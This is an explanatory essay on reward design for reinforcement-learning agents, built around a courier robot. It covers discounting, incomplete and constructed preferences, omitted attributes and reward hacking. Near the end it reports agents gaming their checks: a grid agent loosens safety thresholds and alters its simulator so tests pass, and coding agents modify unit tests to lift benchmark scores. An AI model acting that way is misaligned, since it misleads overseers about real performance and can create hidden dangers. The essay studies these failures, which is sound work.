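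An agent can still pursue such preferences if the engineer changes the learning rule instead of the reward. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an investor by building the recursion into the values that the agent learns to predict. Separating attitudes toward risk from attitudes toward uneven consumption over time may also be useful in public policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a climate planner who accepts uneven consumption over long periods but would pay a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster. The book cites work showing that the separation changes the best carbon tax only when there is risk, but can then change it considerably.

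The courier's designer could more simply use the square root of the total gain over both days as her utility. She is then averse to risk, doesn't care how the total is divided between the days, and has no reason to pay for useless news. A reward can express these preferences if the state includes the running total, though her attitude to Tuesday's gamble then depends on Monday's earnings.

### Would a designer want hyperbolic discounting?

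People often choose a small reward today over a larger one tomorrow, yet prefer the larger one when both are a year away. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed research on choices over time and concluded that the standard discounted model "has little empirical support" (quoted in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*).

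Hyperbolic discounting fits such reversals better. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. With $k = 1$, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, but the tenth cuts the remaining value by only an eleventh. If each step is a day, one dollar now is worth more than 1.10 dollars tomorrow, but 1.10 dollars in 366 days is worth more than one dollar in 365.

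The effect of hyperbolic discounting on behaviour depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues gave an agent a choice of six targets at various distances on a grid. When they replaced a constant discount of 0.8 with a hyperbolic one, a risk-neutral agent chose a nearer target because the hyperbolic discount penalises the first few steps more. Risk-averse agents switched to a more distant target because the hyperbolic discount penalises later steps less.

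If the agent measures delay from the start of the run, its plan is consistent, but the best action depends on how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues criticise an earlier hyperbolic method for using policies that ignore elapsed time, and report better results, including on Atari games, when the policy accounts for it. If the agent instead measures delay from the current step, it will keep abandoning its plans.

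A designer has one good reason to want a discount with this general shape. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of stopping at each step. Its chance of surviving the first step is 74.5 per cent. If it survives ten steps, the risk is almost certainly the lower one, and its chance of surviving the next is about 98.9 per cent. Seen from the start, later steps of delay should therefore reduce a reward's value by a smaller proportion than early ones. But a robot that restarts the discount at every step ignores what its survival so far shows about the risk.

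A designer probably wouldn't want the robot to copy her own preference reversals, because each morning it would drop the plan she approved the night before. A courier robot that has to predict when impatient customers will cancel their orders needs to know how people discount the future, but that knowledge belongs in its model of the town rather than in its reward.

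## What if the designer has no complete function to state?

All the constructions so far assume that the designer can say how good each run is, but real designers often can't. Some have a utility function and rely on it every day, but can't put it into words. Others could describe any part of theirs but would never finish, because too many attributes and circumstances affect it. A designer's preferences can also have gaps, so that she neither prefers one of two runs nor considers them equally good. And some designers answer every question, but change their answer when somebody rephrases the question.

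A utility function that is tacit or very long is still a function, so some reward matches it, even if nobody can write that reward down. If the designer's preferences have gaps, so that some outcomes are left unranked against each other, no single reward matches them. If the designer's answers change with the wording of the questions, it isn't clear that there is anything for a reward to match.

### Functions that are hard to write down

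The courier's designer may watch recordings of two runs and know at once which is better, yet have no idea what a minute is worth to her, just as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Keeney and Raiffa's method suits her because she can answer its questions about coin flips and trade-offs without stating a formula. Her answers also give some evidence that she has a utility function, because her direct judgement of the ordinary run matched the utility of 0.54 calculated from her other answers. Someone guessing probably wouldn't get such a close match.

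She could also skip the formula, watch the robot, and send it a number as a reward after each step. But training might take 10,000 runs of 30 steps, which at five seconds a step is about 417 hours of watching. She would also have to judge a small change in utility at each step, which is harder than choosing between two runs. Researchers therefore often fit a reward to a smaller number of comparisons.

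Better questions can help a designer state a tacit function, but they can't make a long function shorter. Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts about a run could matter to the designer, such as whether the robot scuffed a wall, woke a dog or blocked a doorway. These facts have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If their effects add up independently, 40 numbers are enough to describe them. But a scuff is worse on a listed building than on a garage, and a blocked doorway is worse at a clinic. Including interactions between pairs of facts takes another 780 numbers, and some interactions involve three or more facts.

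The forum essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an "insanely complex" function could in principle model a person's preferences, but doubts that thinking this way is useful. A commenter replies that the true function is no doubt intractable, but a much simpler one can still be a good model. For a designer, this is true as long as the robot stays in situations where the facts the simpler function omits hardly vary. She could answer any particular question about the dog or the doorway, but she can't foresee every question that will matter, so the reward she writes will leave some out, and these omissions can be harmful.

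### Gaps in the preferences

A designer violates the completeness axiom by being unable to compare two outcomes, but not by being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, such as being equally satisfied with an apple or a banana, from being unable to compare two things at all, such as justice and mercy.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether it is appropriate or even convenient to treat the axiom as valid. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought that all the utility axioms describe real people badly, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Some decisions are too hypothetical for an honest answer, and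 others are too complex. A person might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, yet be unwilling to name the exact chances at which the two would be equally good.

The usual test for a gap is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

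For example, suppose the courier's designer scores runs on gain and energy saving. She is sure that the weight on gain should be from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to energy saving, but she has no view about where in that range it should be. She prefers one run to another only if it does at least as well at every weight in the range and better at some. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so she only needs to compare the runs at 0.3 and 0.7.

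| Run | Gain | Energy saving | Value with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Value with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| A, improved | 11 | 2 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

A does better than B with one pair of weights and worse with the other, so she doesn't rank them. The improved run beats A with both pairs, but she still doesn't rank it against B. The gain from A could be anything above 6 and below about 19.3 without giving her a preference either way.

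A single reward has to give A a higher total than B, a lower total or the same total. A higher or lower total expresses a preference that the designer doesn't have. If the totals are the same, the improved run also gets a higher total than B, because it must get a higher total than A. With equal weights, for example, A and B are both worth 6 and the improved run is worth 6.5. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because each run still gets one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

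### A set of utility functions

Aumann kept a single utility function but required less of it. If the designer prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery must have the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent between them, their expected utilities must be equal. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Any weight on gain strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the courier's designer a function of this kind, so she has infinitely many, and they don't all rank A and B the same way.

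The alternative is to keep several functions at once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that suitable preferences with gaps correspond to a set $U$ of utility functions, such that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The set of outcomes must be compact, as every finite set is. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker continuity condition isn't always enough, but it fails only when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. Those failures don't affect a designer who counts in whole euros, minutes and watt-hours.

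In the courier example, $U$ can consist of the two weighted sums in the table. Adding the function with equal weights would not change the preferences that $U$ represents, because a lottery that does at least as well under both sums also does at least as well under their average. More generally, by the uniqueness theorem, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after we add to each set all mixtures and positive multiples of its functions, all constants, and all limits of these.

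The set preserves information that Aumann's single function loses. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), an earlier version of the same paper under a pseudonym, notes that nobody can recover the original preferences from the single function. An engineer who sees only the weights 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether the designer considers A and B exactly equal or has no view about them.

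Even with gaps, the set can rank some plans whose results it can't rank case by case. Caspar Hare's puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, can be adapted to the courier. Suppose the improved B run has a gain of 3 and an energy saving of 10. Under one plan, the robot makes the improved A run if a coin lands heads and the improved B run if it lands tails. Under the other, it makes the ordinary B run on heads and the ordinary A run on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the designer doesn't rank the two results. But the improved plan averages 7 for gain and 6 for energy saving, while the other averages 6.5 and 5.5, so she prefers the improved plan at every weight. Hare argues that choosing the improved plan is right, and anyone who accepts independence and a set of utility functions has to agree.

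Each function in the set can be turned into a reward by setting the reward equal to the change in utility, which gives the robot a list of rewards. Unlike the separate rewards for gain, time and energy, each reward in this list already represents a complete trade-off. The robot can rule out any plan that another plan beats under some functions and at least matches under the rest. It needs a further rule to choose among the remaining plans.

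One such rule is to average the functions, which gives a single reward again. A robot that maximises the average never chooses a plan when the designer prefers another available one. Amartya Sen calls this maximisation, as distinct from optimisation, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. The reward still isn't equal to her preferences, and the difference matters if she would like a say. A robot that has both functions can detect that they disagree about A and B and ask her, which a robot with only the average can't do.

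### What kind of gap is it?

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. Options are incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them in the respect that matters for the choice. The courier's designer may have no common unit for scuffed walls and late parcels, yet be certain that knocking a wall down is worse than arriving a minute late. The lack of a common unit therefore doesn't by itself show that the designer's ranking is incomplete.

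Chang also insists that a comparison is always with respect to something. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. The designer might be able to compare some options that she currently can't once she decides whether the reward should reflect what is good for her business or for the town.

For the gaps that remain, Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small difference can't make comparable people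 incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

The weights model doesn't obey this principle if we read its gaps as incomparability. B is better when the gain from A falls to 6, but she has no ranking when the gain is a cent higher. Some philosophers reject the principle, and Boot argues that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability instead of parity. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza objects that the argument doesn't establish incomparability either, because "better than" may be vague. On that view, it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

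Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that ranges of values can't represent parity. Representing a gap by giving each run a range also loses information in the courier example. A would get 4.4 to 7.6, B would get 4.8 to 7.2, and improved A would get 4.7 to 8.3. The ranges for A and improved A overlap, although she clearly prefers improved A. The set of functions avoids this problem because it compares both runs at the same weights.

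A reward can't reflect the differences between parity, incomparability and vagueness, since all of them leave two runs without a definite order. But they give the designer different reasons for what she does next. If runs A and B are on a par, Chang thinks the designer can commit herself to one, and fixing a weight is a way to do so. If their order is vague, she can sharpen her terms, much as a law might set an exact age for adulthood. If they are incomparable, Chang holds that no choice between them can be objectively rational, and any weight the designer picks is arbitrary.

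### Money pumps and completeness

The money pump argument for transitivity has a counterpart for completeness. Suppose the robot has a contract for the improved A run and accepts any exchange that the designer doesn't rank as worse. It swaps improved A for B, which the designer ranks neither above nor below improved A, and then swaps B for ordinary A. It has lost a unit of gain and received nothing in return. If it also pays a small fee to get improved A back, the cycle can start again.

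This argument is weaker than the one for transitivity, because the designer has no reason to make the first two swaps. The example shows that "accept anything that isn't worse" is a bad policy for someone whose preferences have gaps, but she could follow a better one.

Philosophers have suggested several reasons not to trade improved A for B and then B for ordinary A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nien-hê Hsieh notes that a person who keeps changing careers misses what makes either career worth choosing. That seems right about careers but doesn't help a courier, whose contracts require no devotion. John Broome's reply applies better to the courier. Someone who gives up improved A for B has also, in effect, chosen B over anything worse than improved A, including ordinary A. She can change her mind later, but then she has to disown her earlier choice, and in Broome's view ending up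 worse off isn't irrational in itself. Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it.

An engineer can turn Broome's idea into a rule that the robot never takes an option worse than one it has already given up. After giving up improved A for B, the robot would refuse A, but it could accept A if it had started with B. The robot's state therefore has to include its past offers.

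Defenders of completeness can answer that such a robot behaves as though its preferences had no gaps. Its choice of B over both versions of A fits any weight on gain between 0.3 and about 0.47, so perhaps the designer should have given it one of those weights. This has some force as advice about robots, because a fixed weight protects against the pump without any record of offers. But the weights that fit the robot's choices depend on the order of the offers, and if the robot had kept improved A, a different weight would have fitted. So the money pump gives the designer a reason to build a robot that acts on complete preferences, but no reason to think her own preferences are complete.

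### Answers that change with the question

Where the designer's preferences have a gap, the designer has no answer. Psychologists have also found many cases where people readily give answers that contradict each other. They call such preferences "constructed", meaning that people work them out while answering, partly from how the question is asked.

The best-known experiments compare how people choose between bets with how they price them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 undergraduates pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar, while the long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. The students first chose a bet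 from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

No utility function allows someone to prefer one bet but set a higher selling price on the other. If a selling price is the sure amount exactly as good as the bet, the bet with the higher price must be the better one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers who played with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that it would disappear under proper financial incentives. In their 1979 experiments, students who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of cases without such incentives and in 70 per cent with them.

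*Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* suggests that failures of completeness might explain the reversals. But an ordinary gap in someone's preferences would explain only why choices and prices can disagree, not why they nearly always disagree in the same direction. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered a more specific explanation in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They added choices between each bet and a sure amount, which let them distinguish cyclical preferences from mistaken prices. Only about 10 per cent of the reversals came from cycles, and most came from overpricing the long shot. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people setting a price pay more attention to the size of the prize. A designer who states in euros what each minute and watt-hour is worth might likewise give too much weight to gain.

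The same thing happens when nothing is uncertain. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road-safety programmes. One would cost 55 million dollars a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost 12 million and leave 570. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the more expensive programme. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of these answers implied a preference for the more expensive programme. The programmes differ by 43 million dollars and 70 casualties, so most people who chose valued avoiding a casualty at more than about 614,000 dollars, while nearly everyone who filled in a number valued it at less. An analyst who asked people to choose would therefore write a very different reward from one who asked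 them to fill in the missing number.

Different methods for drawing a utility curve also give different results. The courier's designer said that 7 euros for certain was as good as a coin flip between 0 and 20 euros. If an analyst later asked her what chance of 20 euros, with nothing otherwise, was as good as a certain 7, she would have to say 50 per cent to be consistent. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker (1985) compared these two kinds of question and found systematic differences. With gains, people tended to seem more risk-averse when they named a probability than when they named a certain amount. One explanation is that they start to see the certain amount as already theirs, so getting nothing feels like a loss. If the designer says 60 per cent, the utility of 7 euros on her gain curve rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the utility of the ordinary run rises from 0.54 to 0.58.

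Weights ought to change whenever the range of an attribute does, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people adjust them far too little. Gregory Fischer (1995) found that people adjust weights to the range better when the questions spell out the trade-off, which supports asking about extreme outcomes rather than how "important" energy is.

### Errors, or no function to begin with?

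Someone who regards these inconsistencies as errors can say that the designer has a true utility function, which her answers measure imperfectly. The reversals between choosing and pricing fit this view fairly well. They mostly go in one direction and have a plausible cause, so an analyst can distrust the prices and rely on the choices.

Changing answers also don't prove that the values behind them change. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises decision field theory, a 1993 model by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend in which choices vary even though payoffs are fixed. In the model, a person's attention moves between possible consequences until support for one option passes a threshold. When time is short, the threshold is low and the person is more likely to stay with the status quo. The model implies that the designer would give better answers with more time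 to think. The essay objects that the payoffs people attach to outcomes do change over time.

Bowling and colleagues give a related reply to critics who cite human irrationality against the reward hypothesis. They say that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. The distinction is sound, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. It also applies to a designer who knows what she wants from the courier but plans its routes badly. But people in the experiments on pricing and matching gave conflicting statements of their preferences, so the problem lay in expressing a goal rather than pursuing it. The reply therefore defends the theorem, which presumes that people can express their goals rationally, but it doesn't show that a particular designer can.

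The rival view is that people often have no utility function until somebody asks about their preferences. In the road-safety study, both groups answered sensible questions about the same figures, and it is hard to say which group made the error. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) provide more direct evidence in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then name the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

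The students' prices were orderly but started from an arbitrary number. This weakens the evidence from the courier designer's two matching values of 0.54. If her early answers influenced her later ones, they could agree even though a different first question would have led to a different function. A match is more convincing if the questions come weeks apart and in different forms.

Each view seems right about some preferences. Hardly anyone's preference for 20 euros over 10 depends on the wording, and a designer who has run a delivery business for years may know quite precisely what a late parcel costs her. She is much less likely to know how much she would pay to avoid a small risk to a pedestrian, because she has never had to decide. For preferences like that, writing the reward partly involves deciding what to value, and a reward can equal her utility function only after she has decided.

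She doesn't have to make every such decision at once. If one method gives 7 euros a utility of 0.5 and another gives it 0.6, she can keep both functions in her set and let the robot act on comparisons where they agree. Where they disagree, an analyst can show her the conflict and ask her to settle it, preferably more than once, with the questions reordered. If she settles on 0.5 each time, 0.6 was probably a mistake. If she always keeps whichever answer she gave first, the order of the questions has determined part of the reward.

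## What happens when the stated reward leaves something out?

Designers leave things out of a reward because they can't put them into words, can't foresee that they will matter, or haven't decided how much weight to give them. The agent then learns from a proxy for the designer's utility function. An attribute missing from the proxy has no weight, so the agent gives it up whenever doing so raises the total reward, even slightly.

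### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the courier robot has 100 units of resources to divide between gain, $g$, and battery life, $b$. The designer's utility is $\sqrt{g} + \sqrt{b}$. The best split is 50 units each, which gives a utility of 14.14. If the reward counts only gain, the robot puts all 100 units into gain, and the utility is 10.

Moving the last unit from battery life to gain lowers the designer's utility the most. It raises $\sqrt{g}$ by 0.05 and lowers $\sqrt{b}$ by 1, but the reward includes only the rise. If the robot starts with everything in battery life and gradually shifts resources to gain, the designer's utility climbs from 10 to 14.14 and then falls back to 10. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show where the robot should have stopped.

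Here the loss can't exceed 4.14, because $\sqrt{b}$ never falls below 0. If the omitted term were $\ln b$, the best split would be about 82 to 18, with a utility of 11.95. Utility would drop to about 3.1 with a thousandth of a unit left for the battery and to about −3.8 with a millionth, and it would keep falling without limit as the battery's share approached 0. A designer whose utility is $g + b$ loses nothing, since every split is worth 100. The loss from an omission therefore depends on how quickly the missing attribute's value rises as it runs out, and on how far its term in the utility function can fall.

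### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn this into a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. The proxy reward rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. The robot changes the world gradually, always staying within the resource limit, and eventually makes the proxy reward as high as possible.

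Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

That final state needn't be bad, as the designer with utility $g + b$ shows. The second theorem covers when it must be. Pick any level of utility, however low. The theorem guarantees that optimising any such proxy eventually brings the designer down to that level or below, under two conditions:

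- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, the resource needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approaches zero, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are common. The square-root example has them, but it fails the second condition because battery life cannot go below 0.

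Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but revenue is far easier to measure than well-being. The designers end up worse off than when they started, whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and it assumes that the robot keeps optimising a fixed proxy indefinitely. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* from NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, records doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and about how transparent the conditions are. The first doubt seems fair, because a courier whose battery wears out stops working long before it reaches any mathematical limit. But the model doesn't depend on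 how the robot optimises, so a better learning algorithm offers no protection.

### Proxies that can't mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves things out safely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of one. A proxy reward $R_2$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $R_1$ if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

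$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as tied when the true reward doesn't, or the reverse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that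 pays 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can randomise. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 but a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

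Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, if a proxy is unhackable over all stationary policies, either it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This follows because expected total reward is a linear function of a policy's visit counts. Each policy corresponds to a point in the space of those counts, randomised policies fill a solid region of that space, and each reward has a direction in which scores rise. If the two directions differ, a small step from any point inside the region can raise the score on one reward and lower it on the other, so the proxy is hackable.

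A small step is enough, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that rarely randomise. Both sets still contain solid regions. A finite list of policies is different because it has gaps between its points. The proxy's direction can turn slightly until two policies tie, before any pair reverses order. So for any finite list with at least two different sets of visit counts, some useful unhackable proxy exists, though a designer may not think of it.

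Requiring a reward to be unhackable over the full set of policies is therefore almost as demanding as requiring it to match the designer's whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for someone's broad values. But they also call their definition arguably too strict and warn that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to a bad result. Many of the pairs that make a proxy hackable involve policies that training will never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

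### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy needs for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes, which can be whole histories. The designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows what the environment allows. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

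Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold, $v$, between two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. They expect this to be much worse, because an extremely capable agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

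Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for average performance to reach the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $q$ is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of the results, and $p$ is an upper bound on the chance, averaged over environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome. The bracketed part grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ accounts for the possibility that a good outcome is unreachable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer has to identify about a million good ones before the agent can expect to reach one.

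How alarming this is depends on the values of $v$, $q$ and $p$. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme values. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

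The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you can't infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is good. Designers' preferences don't fit this assumption. The courier's designer could describe 86,751 runs with three curves and three weights because her utility for one run is a good guide to her utility for similar runs. A second version of the theorem lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can remain enormous if outcomes in the same group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Both versions also assume that what is desirable is independent of what is reachable. The results therefore show that an astronomical specification is needed when these assumptions hold, but how closely they match our world remains an open question.

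Marklund and colleagues give an example of a failure that is easier to accept than the general bound. An agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a huge blackout rises. The designers could add a penalty for this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to rule out in advance.

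Coding agents already do something similar on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, which automatically check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. If the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, an agent could earn it by changing the tests.

### What people write when they write rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the undiscounted total reward for a drive that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

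The other two got the order right but still implied a startling attitude to risk. Knox and colleagues calculated the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total reward, then converted it into kilometres per collision. Suppose success earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The two options tie when there are five successful drives for each crash. If the trips are 10 kilometres long and the crash comes halfway, that is one collision every 55 kilometres. For them to tie at one collision every million kilometres, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash at about −1 million, which few people would guess without doing the calculation.

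Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would give a favorable score to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Engineers might also object that a realistic crash penalty would teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, which would help the car learn without redefining the task.

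Some rewards also left out important attributes. A reward for progress that ignores the passengers' experience, for example, may produce violent acceleration. Knox and colleagues confidently identified added rewards for habits that usually go with good driving in 13 of the 19 publications. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that problems persisted in driving rewards, which it sorts into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. It criticises how researchers combine these objectives and how little the rewards respond to the driving context.

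All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 22 of 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design rewards for a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

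A correct answer was 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at most steps, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of states. Most participants (83 per cent) chose numbers by ranking states like this, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

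Participants who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular learning algorithms. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the ranking of rewards by performance at a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at 0.8.

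The study used a single artificial task in a one-hour session, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. But the researchers told participants exactly what counted as success, an advantage that real designers lack. The participants' mistakes came from translating a known goal into rewards. A designer with an incomplete goal can make the same mistakes and also leave things out.

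### When is an approximate reward good enough?

Almost every proxy looks dangerous under strict definitions, but a designer may only need one that leads to a better policy than the one she has. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls a proxy hackable only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to repair a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the resulting optimal policy is no worse than the base policy.

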